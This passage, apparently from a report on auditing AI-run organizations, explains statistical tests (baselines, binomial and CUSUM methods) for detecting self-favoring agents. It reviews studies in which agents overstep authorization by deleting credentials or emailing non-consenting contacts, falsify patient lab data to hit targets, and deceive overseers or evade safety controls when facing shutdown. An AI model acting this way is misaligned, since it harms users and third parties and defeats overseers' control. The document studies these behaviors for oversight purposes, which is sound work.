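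The Court did not choose between the other two figures, and it allowed for one in between. It sent the case back to the trial court to determine, among other things, whether the city's policy was already in effect when the census was taken and how many Black teachers in the city would have preferred to work in districts like Hazelwood. These questions concern how many teachers would have been available to an employer that did not discriminate, and more careful statistical analysis could not have answered them. The Court also left room for data on who had applied. Justice White, in an opinion published with *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), joined the majority but had reservations about how little attention such data had received.

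Justice Stevens argued in dissent that the city belonged in the comparison because about a third of the teachers Hazelwood hired had been living there. He also argued that the choice of baseline mattered less than his colleagues thought. Even against the 5.7% figure, the district had hired 15 Black teachers when one would expect 23. That gap might be too small to prove discrimination on its own, but it still pointed toward discrimination and could not help the district rebut the government's other evidence. His logic seems right to me, and it applies equally to organizations run by AI agents. A small excess over the baseline most favorable to the organization is weak evidence of self-favoring, not evidence of neutrality.

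The Court also held that the trial court had to consider hiring after the law began to apply to the district. The government could point to the whole teaching staff, which was less than 2% Black and more than five standard deviations below even the lower baseline, but many of those teachers had joined before that date. Similarly, if human managers set up the delivery company's reserve before the agents took over, its existence is little evidence about the agents.

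For gap decisions, comparable organizations are harder to find than comparable teachers. Another delivery company has different owners, instructions and vans, so its managers face different questions. Those managers may also favor themselves. If every company in the trade keeps more money than its owners would like, an organization that matches the average has the same fault as the rest. A company run by the same AI model is the worst choice, because the comparison would not reveal a bias that both companies share.

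### The organization's own earlier conduct

A reviewer can also compare an organization with its own past, which keeps the owners, the city and most of the business constant. The delivery company's agents gave self-favoring answers in 58 of their first 100 gap decisions and 72 of their second 100. The later count is 2.8 standard deviations above a fixed baseline of 58%, or about 2.1 after allowing for chance in the first count. This comparison can detect only change, so agents that had favored themselves 72% of the time from the first day would pass. It also misleads if the business has changed in a way that gives a faithful agent more reason to favor the organization. And it can miss an organization that changes its reasoning whenever doing so benefits it, because its average may stay the same. The PCAOB describes a similar pattern in accounting estimates. If a company's estimates sit at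 one end of the reasonable range one year and at the other end the next, the auditor should consider whether management is using the swing to reach a result it wants, such as making up for a poor year.

### Giving the owners the benefit of the doubt

All the baselines so far are meant to predict what a neutral or typical decision-maker would do. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, suggests a stricter one. It treats the agent as a fiduciary, who must put the principal's interests first. *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (DeMott, 2014) connects that duty to how an agent reads instructions. Under this baseline, a faithful agent resolves doubts in the principal's interest.

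The baseline is still above zero, because what is good for the organization is often good for the owners as well. Suppose that in 100 gap decisions, the merits clearly favor the organization in 55, clearly favor the other side in 35, and are evenly balanced in 10. A neutral decision-maker would split the balanced cases and favor the organization 60 times. An agent that gives the owners the benefit of the doubt would favor it 55 times. The two baselines differ only in the close cases, and the choice between them depends on whether being faithful means being impartial or leaning slightly toward the owners.

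A good argument for the stricter view is that agents know more than the owners and decide first, so if they split the close cases evenly, nobody can tell an honest split from a convenient one. But owners who hired managers to handle small questions may not want to be asked about every doubtful renewal. The rule also depends on someone's judgment about which cases are close, so it still needs the re-deciders, whose split votes are the obvious guide. And because the rule describes how agents ought to behave, breaking it shows that they fell short of a demanding standard, not that they systematically favor themselves. Owners who want to hold their agents to the rule can add a sentence to the instructions saying so.

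### The delivery company's baseline

Back at the invented company, the re-deciders pick self-favoring answers 60% of the time. The reviewer also finds a similar company in the next city, run by people, whose managers did so in 63% of comparable decisions. If the agents should have given the owners the benefit of the doubt, the baseline would be about 55%. The organization's 130 self-favoring resolutions then look like this:

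| Baseline | Share | Expected out of 200 | Excess | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 50% | 100 | 30 | 4.2 |
| Doubts resolved for the owners | 55% | 110 | 20 | 2.8 |
| Re-decision | 60% | 120 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Company in the next city | 63% | 126 | 4 | 0.6 |

Someone could choose the top row to condemn the agents or the bottom row to clear them. The reviewer relies on re-decision because it starts from the actual decisions under review and the owners' instructions. As a check, the owners decide 40 of the blind files, chosen at random. They choose the self-favoring answer in 22, and the re-deciders choose it in 24 of the same files, which is close enough to leave the baseline unchanged.

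An excess of 1.4 standard deviations is too small to establish a lean, but the reviewer should say how much that result depends on the baseline. If the true baseline is 58% or lower, the excess reaches two standard deviations. The re-deciders' baseline could easily be two points too high if the agents' files left out a few options that would have suited the owners. Publishing the 58% figure lets the owners judge the result themselves, since they may have a view on whether that baseline is plausible even if they have none about standard deviations.

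Like the auditors, the reviewer should also list the cases where the agents and the re-deciders gave different answers, sorted by direction. A net excess of ten could come from ten disagreements that all favor the organization, or from 45 that favor the organization and 35 that favor the owners. The second looks much more like ordinary differences of opinion.

None of this helps much if the reviewer picks the baseline after seeing the count, so the written plan should specify it. The agents should have no say in the choice either. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* describes experiments in which people were willing to let a supposedly fair coin decide their payoffs only if they could fudge the result. The reviewer, not the company's agents, should therefore recruit the re-deciders and write the case files.

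## What AI agents do when instructions are silent

The re-deciders at the delivery company are people who read each file at leisure, away from the work. An AI agent in the middle of a task may be quicker to go ahead on its own. If so, an organization run by AI agents will produce many self-favoring resolutions, especially on autonomy, even if its agents give no weight to the organization's gain. Researchers have begun to measure how agents fill gaps in their instructions, and most of their studies count overreach whether or not the agent benefits from it.

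### Acting instead of asking

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which edit files and run commands, on 69 tasks such as deleting old copies of code or silencing an alert. Each task had one safe action. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They ran all 2,208 versions on five pairings of a model with a harness, the software that carries out the model's commands, and no human approved the steps.

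Depending on the pairing, agents acted in 48% to 83% of runs. They acted on the wrong object or did more than the task needed in 27% to 46% of all runs, or 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. The biggest influence was whether the instruction named a unique target. When it did, agents acted correctly and did no more than necessary in 67.9% of the runs with an action, compared with only 8.6% when the instruction used a phrase like "the old one" that matched several objects.

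Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread to a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The difference was no more than five percentage points in any pairing, but this was a fairly weak test because only the wording of the instruction changed.

Agents also took over-scoped actions most often on shared systems. On seven kinds of single-object task, such as those involving a file or a package, the rate of over-scoped action ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%. It was 59.8% for tasks that control how software is released and how traffic reaches it, and 77.2% for tasks on infrastructure and monitoring, though Ji and colleagues treat the last figure as a trend and not a precise estimate. Their explanation is that a change to a shared mechanism affects everything that runs through it. At the delivery company, an agent that changes the routing rules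 to help one late van could reroute the whole fleet.

How often an agent asks a question depends mainly on its model, but also on its harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in one harness and 44.5% in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex software but in 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user. A reviewer who finds that the delivery company's agents rarely consulted the owners should therefore check whether those agents had a convenient way to ask.

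### What a written boundary changes

AI agents given a harmless request sometimes do things the user didn't ask for. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder containing junk, project files, and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Agents in three of the four coding products tested deleted the passwords. The benchmark has 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs across those four products and six models. Fixed rules flag a run as overeager if the agent takes any of the out-of-scope actions listed in advance for that scenario.

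The researchers ran 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 was never overeager with the paragraph, but was overeager in 13 of 76 runs (17.1%) without it. For two other models in the same product, the rate rose without the paragraph from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8%.

The 17-point jump is probably too large to generalize, because the researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand to isolate this one feature. In the full benchmark, which also varied things like the style of the request and the clutter in the folder, the difference for the same product and model shrank to 2.6 points, and no single feature had a statistically significant effect. One of the 76-scenario tests also gave 21.1% on one attempt and 6.6% on another. Stating the boundary seems to help a great deal in some situations,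 but these results don't show that it usually does.

The choice of product had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. A person re-labeled 50 of the runs and found that the labeling rules had missed no overeager runs, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms.

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) made a similar comparison in a setting closer to the delivery company. He simulated a small investment firm in Hong Kong with 415 invented contact records and told an agent to email quarterly updates. One version of its instructions limited the emails to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. The other said only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". A simulated manager then sent six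 increasingly impatient messages about the number of people reached, none of which gave permission to go further. The agent emailed people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs when the instructions stated the limits and in 13 of 15 when they did not. In the worst run it contacted 220 people, of whom 14 were eligible.

Hong Kong law requires consent whether or not the instructions mention it, so a reviewer would have faulted any single mailing, and these were not gap decisions in the full sense. But the experiment also showed that the firm's records influenced which limit the agent ignored. With one set of records, ignoring the professional-investor condition raised the number of possible recipients from 14 to 94, and the agent ignored that condition. With another, ignoring that condition would have raised the number only from 8 to 19, while ignoring consent raised it to 140, and the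 agent ignored consent in all 15 runs.

Voroshilov concludes that the agent gives up whichever limit is easiest to give up, regardless of its legal weight. The figures don't fully support this, because ignoring consent would also have added more people in the first case. Either way, the same agent with the same instructions behaved differently when the records differed, so a baseline measured at one company may not suit another.

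### Overreach in everyday tasks

Most of these tests involve programming or a single invented firm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, instead began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions. They collected these from online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. In one, a user lets an agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts a reply there from the user's account.

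For each case, the researchers wrote down the instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions would exceed the user's authorization. They then built 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare; 44 reproduce the original cases and 242 are variations. They ran every task with four recent models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 configurations.

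Overall, agents overreached about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, they overreached in 17.9% of runs when the action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. They overreached more under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted in their environment (17.6%).

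Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But they did not assign agents to ask or not, and the tasks that prompt a question may also have clearer boundaries.

The 19.2% rate is not an estimate of how often agents overreach in everyday use. Every task is based on a case in which an agent had already overreached, which probably pushes the rate up. But the researchers counted only actions they had listed beforehand, so they would have missed other kinds of overreach.

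*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports much higher rates, from 43% to 61% for the most capable models. "Drift" here means crossing a boundary during a task, not organizational drift. Each of the benchmark's 648 tasks offers a slow route within the rules and a tempting shortcut outside them, which may explain the higher rates. The shortcuts were usually unnecessary, since at least one run succeeded without breaking the rules on 86% of the tasks analyzed. More capable models crossed boundaries more often in this benchmark, but Zhang, Li and colleagues found no relationship between how many tasks a configuration completed and how often it overreached.

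### Pressure to meet a target

An agent may be given a rule and a target that is hard to reach without breaking the rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios of this kind. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a medical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' lab results were data entry errors and changed them.

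Four language models scored each run for severity, but no model scored its own runs. Among 12 models, the share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and it was at least 25% for nine of them. Each scenario had two wordings, one that demanded the target and one that only made clear how much it mattered. A model broke the rules under both wordings in 109 pairs, only under the first in 50, and only under the second in 30.

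Since these instructions contained explicit rules, the rates are not baselines for decisions that instructions don't address, but they show how unstable any baseline could be. In two scenarios with nearly the same technical task, models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. The violation rate rose between older and newer model versions in four product families and fell in five, although most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. If the delivery company's agents moved to a new model halfway through the year, the upgrade could explain the rise from 58 to 72 self-favoring resolutions per hundred, so the reviewer should record when it happened.

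### Groups of agents

A group of agents runs the delivery company, and a group may behave differently from a single agent. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same tasks to one agent and to a team of agents with different roles, all running on the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to solve a business problem drawn from a US federal enforcement action, such as raising a regional bank's profits. In the other two, a software team had to build a news recommendation system and a system for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis.

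The researchers scored results on business value and on what they call ethics. For the consultancy, the ethics score measured how closely a proposal followed Claude's constitution. For the software tasks, it measured how much misinformation the system recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business value and lower on ethics than single agents. People also rated 74 consultancy proposals without knowing their source, and their ethics ratings averaged 0.38 out of 1 for teams and 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, but that accounted for only about a fifth of the difference in ethics scores.

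Shen and colleagues suggest two explanations, based on the agents' messages. When a manager agent splits up a task, each worker sees only its own part and may overlook a limit that applies to the whole task. Agents also failed to correct one another. Some that raised ethical concerns stopped receiving emails from their colleagues, and one that had designed a fairly balanced news system approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible.

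The gap between single agents and teams did not appear with every model. With GPT-4.1, both scored low on ethics. With GPT-5-mini, single agents did much better than teams on business value, because the model had trouble following instructions such as the required email format. Scoring the OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification produced differences in only some scenarios.

The gap was also smaller on most tasks with a newer Claude model, Opus 4.5. The ethics penalty for working as a team fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consulting task and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but stayed at about 0.142 in the news task. So a team of agents is not always less careful than one agent, but a reviewer can't assume that testing a single agent predicts how the team will behave.

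### Overreach and self-favoring

An agent overreaches when it does something it wasn't entitled to do, and it is self-favoring when its decision benefits its own company. A delivery company's agent that refunds every customer on a street because one parcel was late has overreached, but the company loses money. An agent that keeps a surplus when its instructions don't mention surpluses has favored the company without overreaching. Renewing a large contract without asking might be both.

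The studies counted quite different things, and in most of them the organization or agent had little to gain:

| Study | Counted as a violation | Likely beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Acting on the wrong object or too broadly | Usually nobody |
| Qu and colleagues | Out-of-scope actions on a harmless request | Usually nobody |
| Voroshilov | Emails to people outside the permitted group | The manager who wanted more recipients |
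| Li and colleagues | Serious rule-breaking to reach a target | Whoever set the target |
| Shen and colleagues | Low scores against a published standard | The client |

An agent that overreaches always gains in one narrow sense, because it acts without permission and the definition of self-favoring includes more autonomy. When a faithful agent could either act or ask, an agent that is generally inclined to act will choose the self-favoring option more than half the time. The studies therefore support a baseline above 50% for an organization run by AI agents, at least for decisions about autonomy, but they do not show that agents act out of self-interest. They also do not give a percentage that a reviewer could use as the baseline, because none of them measured how often agents choose the self-favoring option when several options are defensible.

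*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing self-interest. In its 35 office scenarios, an agent doing routine work discovers a threat to itself, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of its data or computing power. It also finds an improper way to respond, such as deceiving its overseers or getting around a safety control. Ten models each ran every scenario 25 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misbehaved, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved most, and misbehavior rates differed by as much as 62 percentage points. Some models will therefore take harmful action when their own position is at risk. However, reviewing a single decision could catch such behavior, so the results offer little evidence about agents that quietly prefer the convenient option among reasonable ones.

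At the invented delivery company, 36 of the 60 autonomy decisions (60%) were self-favoring. If each was a choice between acting and asking, that share is within the range for Ji and colleagues' agents, which acted in 48% to 83% of runs. The comparison is rough, because those agents did software chores, which differ a lot from running a delivery company. Still, it gives the reviewer little reason to suspect more than an ordinary habit of going ahead.

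The same habit is a less convincing explanation for the resource decisions, 72% of which were self-favoring. Keeping a surplus takes no action, so an agent with a bias toward action might be more likely to spend the money or pay it out. The reviewer should therefore report the re-decision baseline separately for each kind of decision. Even if the autonomy decisions come from habit alone, the owners may still want to change the instructions, because the agents are making choices the owners might have wanted to make themselves.

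### Why similar agents are poor comparators

A copy of the company's own model would be a poor re-decider, because the comparison would hide any lean that the two share. Asking several copies and taking the majority answer makes this worse. Suppose people would choose the self-favoring answer in 60% of cases. If each of three copies independently has a 70% chance of choosing it in every case, the chance that at least two of them do so is

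3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ ≈ 0.78.

A vote can average out random mistakes, but it exaggerates a tendency that every voter has.

A model from a different developer is a better comparator, because habits vary widely between models. Ji and colleagues found that Haiku often asked questions in both harnesses, while DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever did. But models from several developers share some tendencies. In the same study, the models from three developers all largely ignored the possible damage, and all four models that Zhang, Li and colleagues tested overreached more under ordinary pressure than under malicious instructions. Agreement between two developers' models is therefore only modest evidence that an answer is neutral.

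A reviewer who wants to use a model anyway can first test it against people by having both re-decide the same 40 blind files from the delivery company. Say the people choose the self-favoring answer in 24 files (60%) and the model does so in 29 (72.5%). Forty files are too few to measure the difference precisely, but they are enough to show the risk. At the model's rate, the baseline for all 200 decisions would be 145 self-favoring resolutions. The company's 130 would look low by comparison, even though it is ten above the people's baseline of 120.

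## Testing whether the lean is larger than chance

The re-deciders would have favored the invented delivery company in 120 of its 200 gap decisions, and the agents did so in 130. A faithful agent would not favor the company exactly 120 times every year, because close cases can go either way. The reviewer therefore has to work out how often a faithful agent would reach 130 by chance.

### The binomial test

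Suppose that the decisions are independent and that a faithful agent gives a self-favoring answer to each with probability b, the baseline. Any particular sequence of k self-favoring answers and n − k others then has probability b^k × (1 − b)^(n−k). Many sequences contain the same number of self-favoring answers, and C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) counts them. The probability of exactly k self-favoring answers is therefore

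P(k) = C(n, k) × b^k × (1 − b)^(n−k).

The binomial test adds up this probability for the observed count and every higher one. If eight of ten decisions favor the organization and the baseline is even odds, the sum is (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or 5.5%. For 130 of 200 against a baseline of 60%, it is about 8%. A reviewer who would also have reported a lean toward the owners should double the figure to about 17%, which makes the test two-sided. By convention, statisticians start to doubt chance as an explanation when the result is below 5%. The 17% is roughly how often faithful agents would miss the baseline by at least this much in either direction, not the probability that the agents are faithful.

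The standardized difference, the excess measured in standard deviations as in *Hazelwood*, is a quick approximation to the same test. A decision scored 1 or 0 has variance b(1 − b), and the variances of independent decisions add up, which gives

z = (k − nb) / √(nb(1 − b)).

For the company, z is 10 / 6.9, or 1.4, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the two-sided 5% level. This approximation assumes the count follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points, so the exact sum is safer for a record this size.

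Both versions give every decision the same b. If the chances vary from case to case, the variance is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is smaller than the variance from using their average as b. With 120 decisions at 0.8 and 80 at 0.3, the expected count is still 120, but the standard deviation is 6.0 and z rises to 1.7. The simple formula therefore slightly favors the agents by making a lean harder to detect.

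### How many decisions a test needs

A test can also miss a lean that is really there. Its power is the chance that it detects a lean of a given size. To detect a true share p with 80% power, the gap between p and b must cover two distances: 1.96 standard errors to reach the line for a finding, and another 0.84 so that the observed share passes that line four times in five. Solving for n gives

n = [(1.96 √(b(1 − b)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − b)]².

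If the true share is 60% and the baseline is 50%, the test needs ((0.980 + 0.412) / 0.1)² ≈ 194 decisions, so the company's 200 would be just enough.

But the company's baseline is 60%, and a true share of 65% would be only five points above it. Detecting that difference takes about 742 decisions, or nearly four years' worth. With 200 decisions, the chance of detecting it is about 30%, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the agents don't favor themselves. The reviewer should do this calculation before collecting data. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing AI models, has a function that calculates how many test items are needed to detect a given gap.

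### One policy applied ten times

The formulas above assume that the 200 decisions are independent, but ten renewals made under one policy are not. Xie (2026) also argues, in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, that a deployed model's outputs depend on one another because each one responds to a context that earlier outputs helped create. For example, the delivery company's agents may look up how they handled the last surplus before deciding about the next one.

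Suppose every policy covers m decisions, and any two decisions under the same policy have correlation ρ. Each of the m decisions contributes its own variance, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ times as much again. The variance is therefore larger than it would be for independent decisions by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. Take groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, both invented for the example. With a 60% baseline, a correlation of 0.3 means that one self-favoring answer under a policy raises the chance of another under the same policy to 72%. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 decisions carry as much information as 200 / 3.7, or about 54, independent ones. Every z shrinks by √3.7, or 1.92. The 4.2 standard deviations against even odds become 2.2, and the 1.4 against the re-decision baseline becomes 0.75.

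More decisions under the same policies add little information. If each of the company's 20 policies covered 20 decisions, the record would double to 400, but it would be equivalent to only 60 independent decisions, up from 54. That number could never exceed 20 / 0.3, or about 67, however often the agents applied those policies. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) derives a similar limit for repeated scientific experiments. It also finds that the correlation cannot be estimated from one yes-or-no result per experiment, so the reviewer needs several decisions under at least some of the policies.

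Real groups differ in size, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that copes with this:

SE = √(SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)).

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, x̄ is the overall share, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different decisions in the same group. Suppose all ten renewals under one policy favored the organization. Each pair then contributes 0.35², and the 90 pairs contribute 11.0 in total. The ordinary variance of all 200 decisions contributes 45.5, so this one policy increases the variance by about a quarter. A group whose share is close to the average adds little and may even reduce the total. The correction is unreliable when there are only a few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* examines it on clustered test questions and recommends a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly.

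Without the policy tags in the company's record, the reviewer would have to guess the design effect. Whether they use 1 or 3.7 matters more than whether the test is exact or approximate.

### A baseline with its own error

So far the 60% baseline has been treated as exact. If the reviewer could afford only 50 re-decisions and 30 of them were self-favoring, the baseline has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

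or about seven percentage points. A rough 95% range runs from 46% to 74%. The agents' 65% is well inside it.

The agents' own share has a standard error of 3.4 points. Errors from separate sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error of the five-point gap is √(6.9² + 3.4²), or 7.7 points. This lowers z from 1.4 to 0.65. With 200 re-decisions, z would be about 1.0. Comparing the agents' and re-deciders' answers case by case, as in a matched-pairs test, removes some of this noise because both are answering the same questions.

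Reducing the error on the agents' side won't solve this. If a reviewer spends a month adding another 200 decisions to the record and no time on re-decisions, the baseline still has a seven-point error. Even odds have no sampling error, which may be part of their appeal, but a roughly correct estimate is still a better baseline than a precise figure that is wrong.

### Several tests and many dates

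The reviewer has at least three leans to test: resources, autonomy and oversight. If the agents are faithful and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in three independent tests is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

Holm's procedure corrects for running several tests. The reviewer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* applies the correction to every comparison, including those a user might want to leave out of the report. It also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected proportion of false findings among those reported and is better suited to screening twenty kinds of decision for leads to follow up.

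For simplicity, we assume the re-deciders' baseline is 60% for each kind of decision. The autonomy decisions (36 of 60) then match it exactly, and the oversight decisions (22 of 40) fall slightly below. For resources, the agents favored the organization 72 times against an expected 60, an excess of 2.4 standard deviations. The exact two-sided probability is about 1.7%, and so is Holm's first threshold (5% / 3). The two are so close that the third decimal place shouldn't decide the result. If resource decisions are as tightly grouped as in the earlier example, the excess drops to about 1.3 standard deviations. Still, the excess in the whole record comes from resource decisions, so the reviewer should look at those first.

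Choosing when to test causes the same problem. A reviewer who tests at the 5% level after every quarter, and stops as soon as a result is significant, has about a 13% chance of accusing faithful agents within the year. With ten tests the chance is about 19%, and with unlimited tests a false alarm is eventually certain. Xie raises this problem for deployed AI systems and recommends methods whose guarantees hold no matter when the reviewer stops.

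One such method works like a bet, an idea that *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applies to AI monitoring. A gambler starts with one dollar and suspects that the agents favor the organization 70% of the time. Before each decision, she bets at odds that are fair if the true rate is 60%. A self-favoring decision multiplies her money by 0.7 / 0.6, and any other decision multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.4. If the true rate is 60%, she breaks even on average, since 0.6 × (0.7 / 0.6) + 0.4 × (0.3 / 0.4) = 1, so her chance of ever holding 20 dollars is at most one in twenty, however often anyone checks.

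On the company's record she has about 4 cents after the first 100 decisions and 91 cents after all 200, so betting on her suspicion has made her no money. The guarantee holds only if 60% is still the right chance for someone who has seen all the earlier decisions. That isn't true when one policy settles ten decisions, so she should bet once per policy.

### Large and small decisions

In a plain count, many small concessions can cancel a few large gains. For example, an organization could concede on uniforms and parking while keeping the surplus and extending its own leases.

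If each decision has a weight wᵢ for its stakes, the weighted excess is Σwᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ), where xᵢ is 1 for a self-favoring answer and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the baseline chance of a self-favoring answer. Its standard deviation is √(Σwᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). Suppose the coders gave 20 of the company's decisions a weight of 10 and the other 180 a weight of 1, and the agents favored the organization in 18 of the large decisions and 112 of the small ones, close to the 108 expected for the small ones. The weighted count is 292 against an expected 228, an excess of 64 with a standard deviation of about 22.9, so z is 2.8, compared with 1.4 for the plain count.

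If the agents had conceded ten more small decisions, the unweighted count would have matched the baseline exactly, but the weighted excess would still have been 2.4 standard deviations.

The weighted test relies on much less evidence, though. Its effective sample size, by the usual formula (Σw)² / Σw², is about 66 decisions, and most of the result comes from the 20 large ones. If five of those are leases extended under one policy, they are not independent, and 2.8 is too high. A reviewer who tried three sets of weights and reported one also needs to correct for multiple tests. With only 20 large decisions, reading each one closely is at least as useful as the statistic.

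### A steady lean and a growing one

The delivery company favored itself in 58 of the first hundred decisions and 72 of the second. Against a constant baseline of 60%, it was two decisions below in the first half and twelve above in the second. An organization that favored itself in 65 of each hundred would have the same total, but the pattern would suggest a different cause. A steady lean could be a habit the model had from the first day, while a growing one is closer to drift.

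To test the rise, the reviewer pools the two halves to get 65% and divides the difference by its standard error:

(0.72 − 0.58) / √(0.65 × 0.35 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.1.

The statistic of 2.1 passes the 5% threshold, but correcting for the design effect of 3.7 reduces it to 1.1. The test also assumes that the reviewer decided in advance to split the record in the middle. A reviewer who tried every split and kept the one with the largest difference would often get at least 2.1 from a record with no trend.

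A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids choosing a split. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the standard form:

Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − b − K).

The chart starts at zero. K is an allowance, usually about half the shift that the reviewer wants to catch. With b = 0.60 and K = 0.05, each self-favoring answer adds 0.35 and any other answer subtracts 0.65. Two self-favoring answers bring the chart to 0.70, and one answer for the owners then lowers it to 0.05. Because the chart can't go below zero, a long run of answers for the owners can't hide a later lean. The reviewer raises an alarm when the chart crosses a line set in advance.

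In the company's first hundred decisions, the chart tends downward by 0.07 per decision and keeps returning to zero. In the second hundred, it tends upward at the same speed and ends the year at 7 or higher. At that speed, the chart would take about 70 decisions to cross a warning line at 5 and about 140 to cross one at 10, so a lower line gives earlier warnings but more false ones. To set the line, the reviewer can simulate faithful decisions at the baseline for several thousand separate years, grouped by policy as in the real record, and choose the line that only one year in twenty crosses.

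Hospitals also have uneven cases, since a surgeon who takes the sickest patients will lose more of them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes risk-adjusted charts that track departures from the performance expected for the patients treated. It also mentions a related sequential test that researchers later applied to death records from Bristol, where too many children had died after heart surgery, and from the practice of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered patients. For gap decisions, risk adjustment means replacing b with pᵢ. Renewing software that the vans cannot run without (pᵢ = 0.95) then adds nothing to the chart, while failing to tell the owners about a serious complaint (pᵢ = 0.1) adds 0.85.

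Researchers already use these charts on AI systems, for example in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), but the settings may not carry over from one model to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. The rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. The delivery company's reviewer should reset the line whenever the agents move to a new model. Xie adds that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn or face changing inputs. An alarm means that something shifted, and it is as reasonable to check the mix of cases first as to check the agents.

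### Lean and scatter

The agents and the re-deciders can disagree often without any lean. Whether AI errors are mostly consistent or mostly scattered is the subject of Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where all of its error comes from variance.

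A reviewer can split the error on a gap decision into bias and variance by running the agents repeatedly on the same case file. Suppose the re-deciders chose the answer that favors the owners, and the agents chose the self-favoring one in 9 of 10 runs. If a self-favoring answer counts as 1 and the other as 0, the error is 0.9, of which 0.81 is bias² and 0.09 is variance. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is then 10%. If the agents chose the self-favoring answer in only 3 of 10 runs, the error is 0.3, of which 0.09 is bias² and 0.21 is variance, so error-incoherence is 70%.

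A lean requires an agent's biases on single cases to point the same way. An agent that consistently keeps too much money and consistently hands over too many decisions has a large bias on both kinds of case, but the two may cancel in the overall count.

Scatter doesn't easily produce a lean either, because it pulls the share of self-favoring decisions toward one half. An agent that decided a fifth of its two-answer cases by coin flip and the rest faithfully would favor the organization in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58% of them, below the 60% baseline. With a baseline of 40%, the same agent would reach 42% and seem to lean slightly toward itself. Scatter therefore cannot explain the company's 65%, except as luck in a single year.

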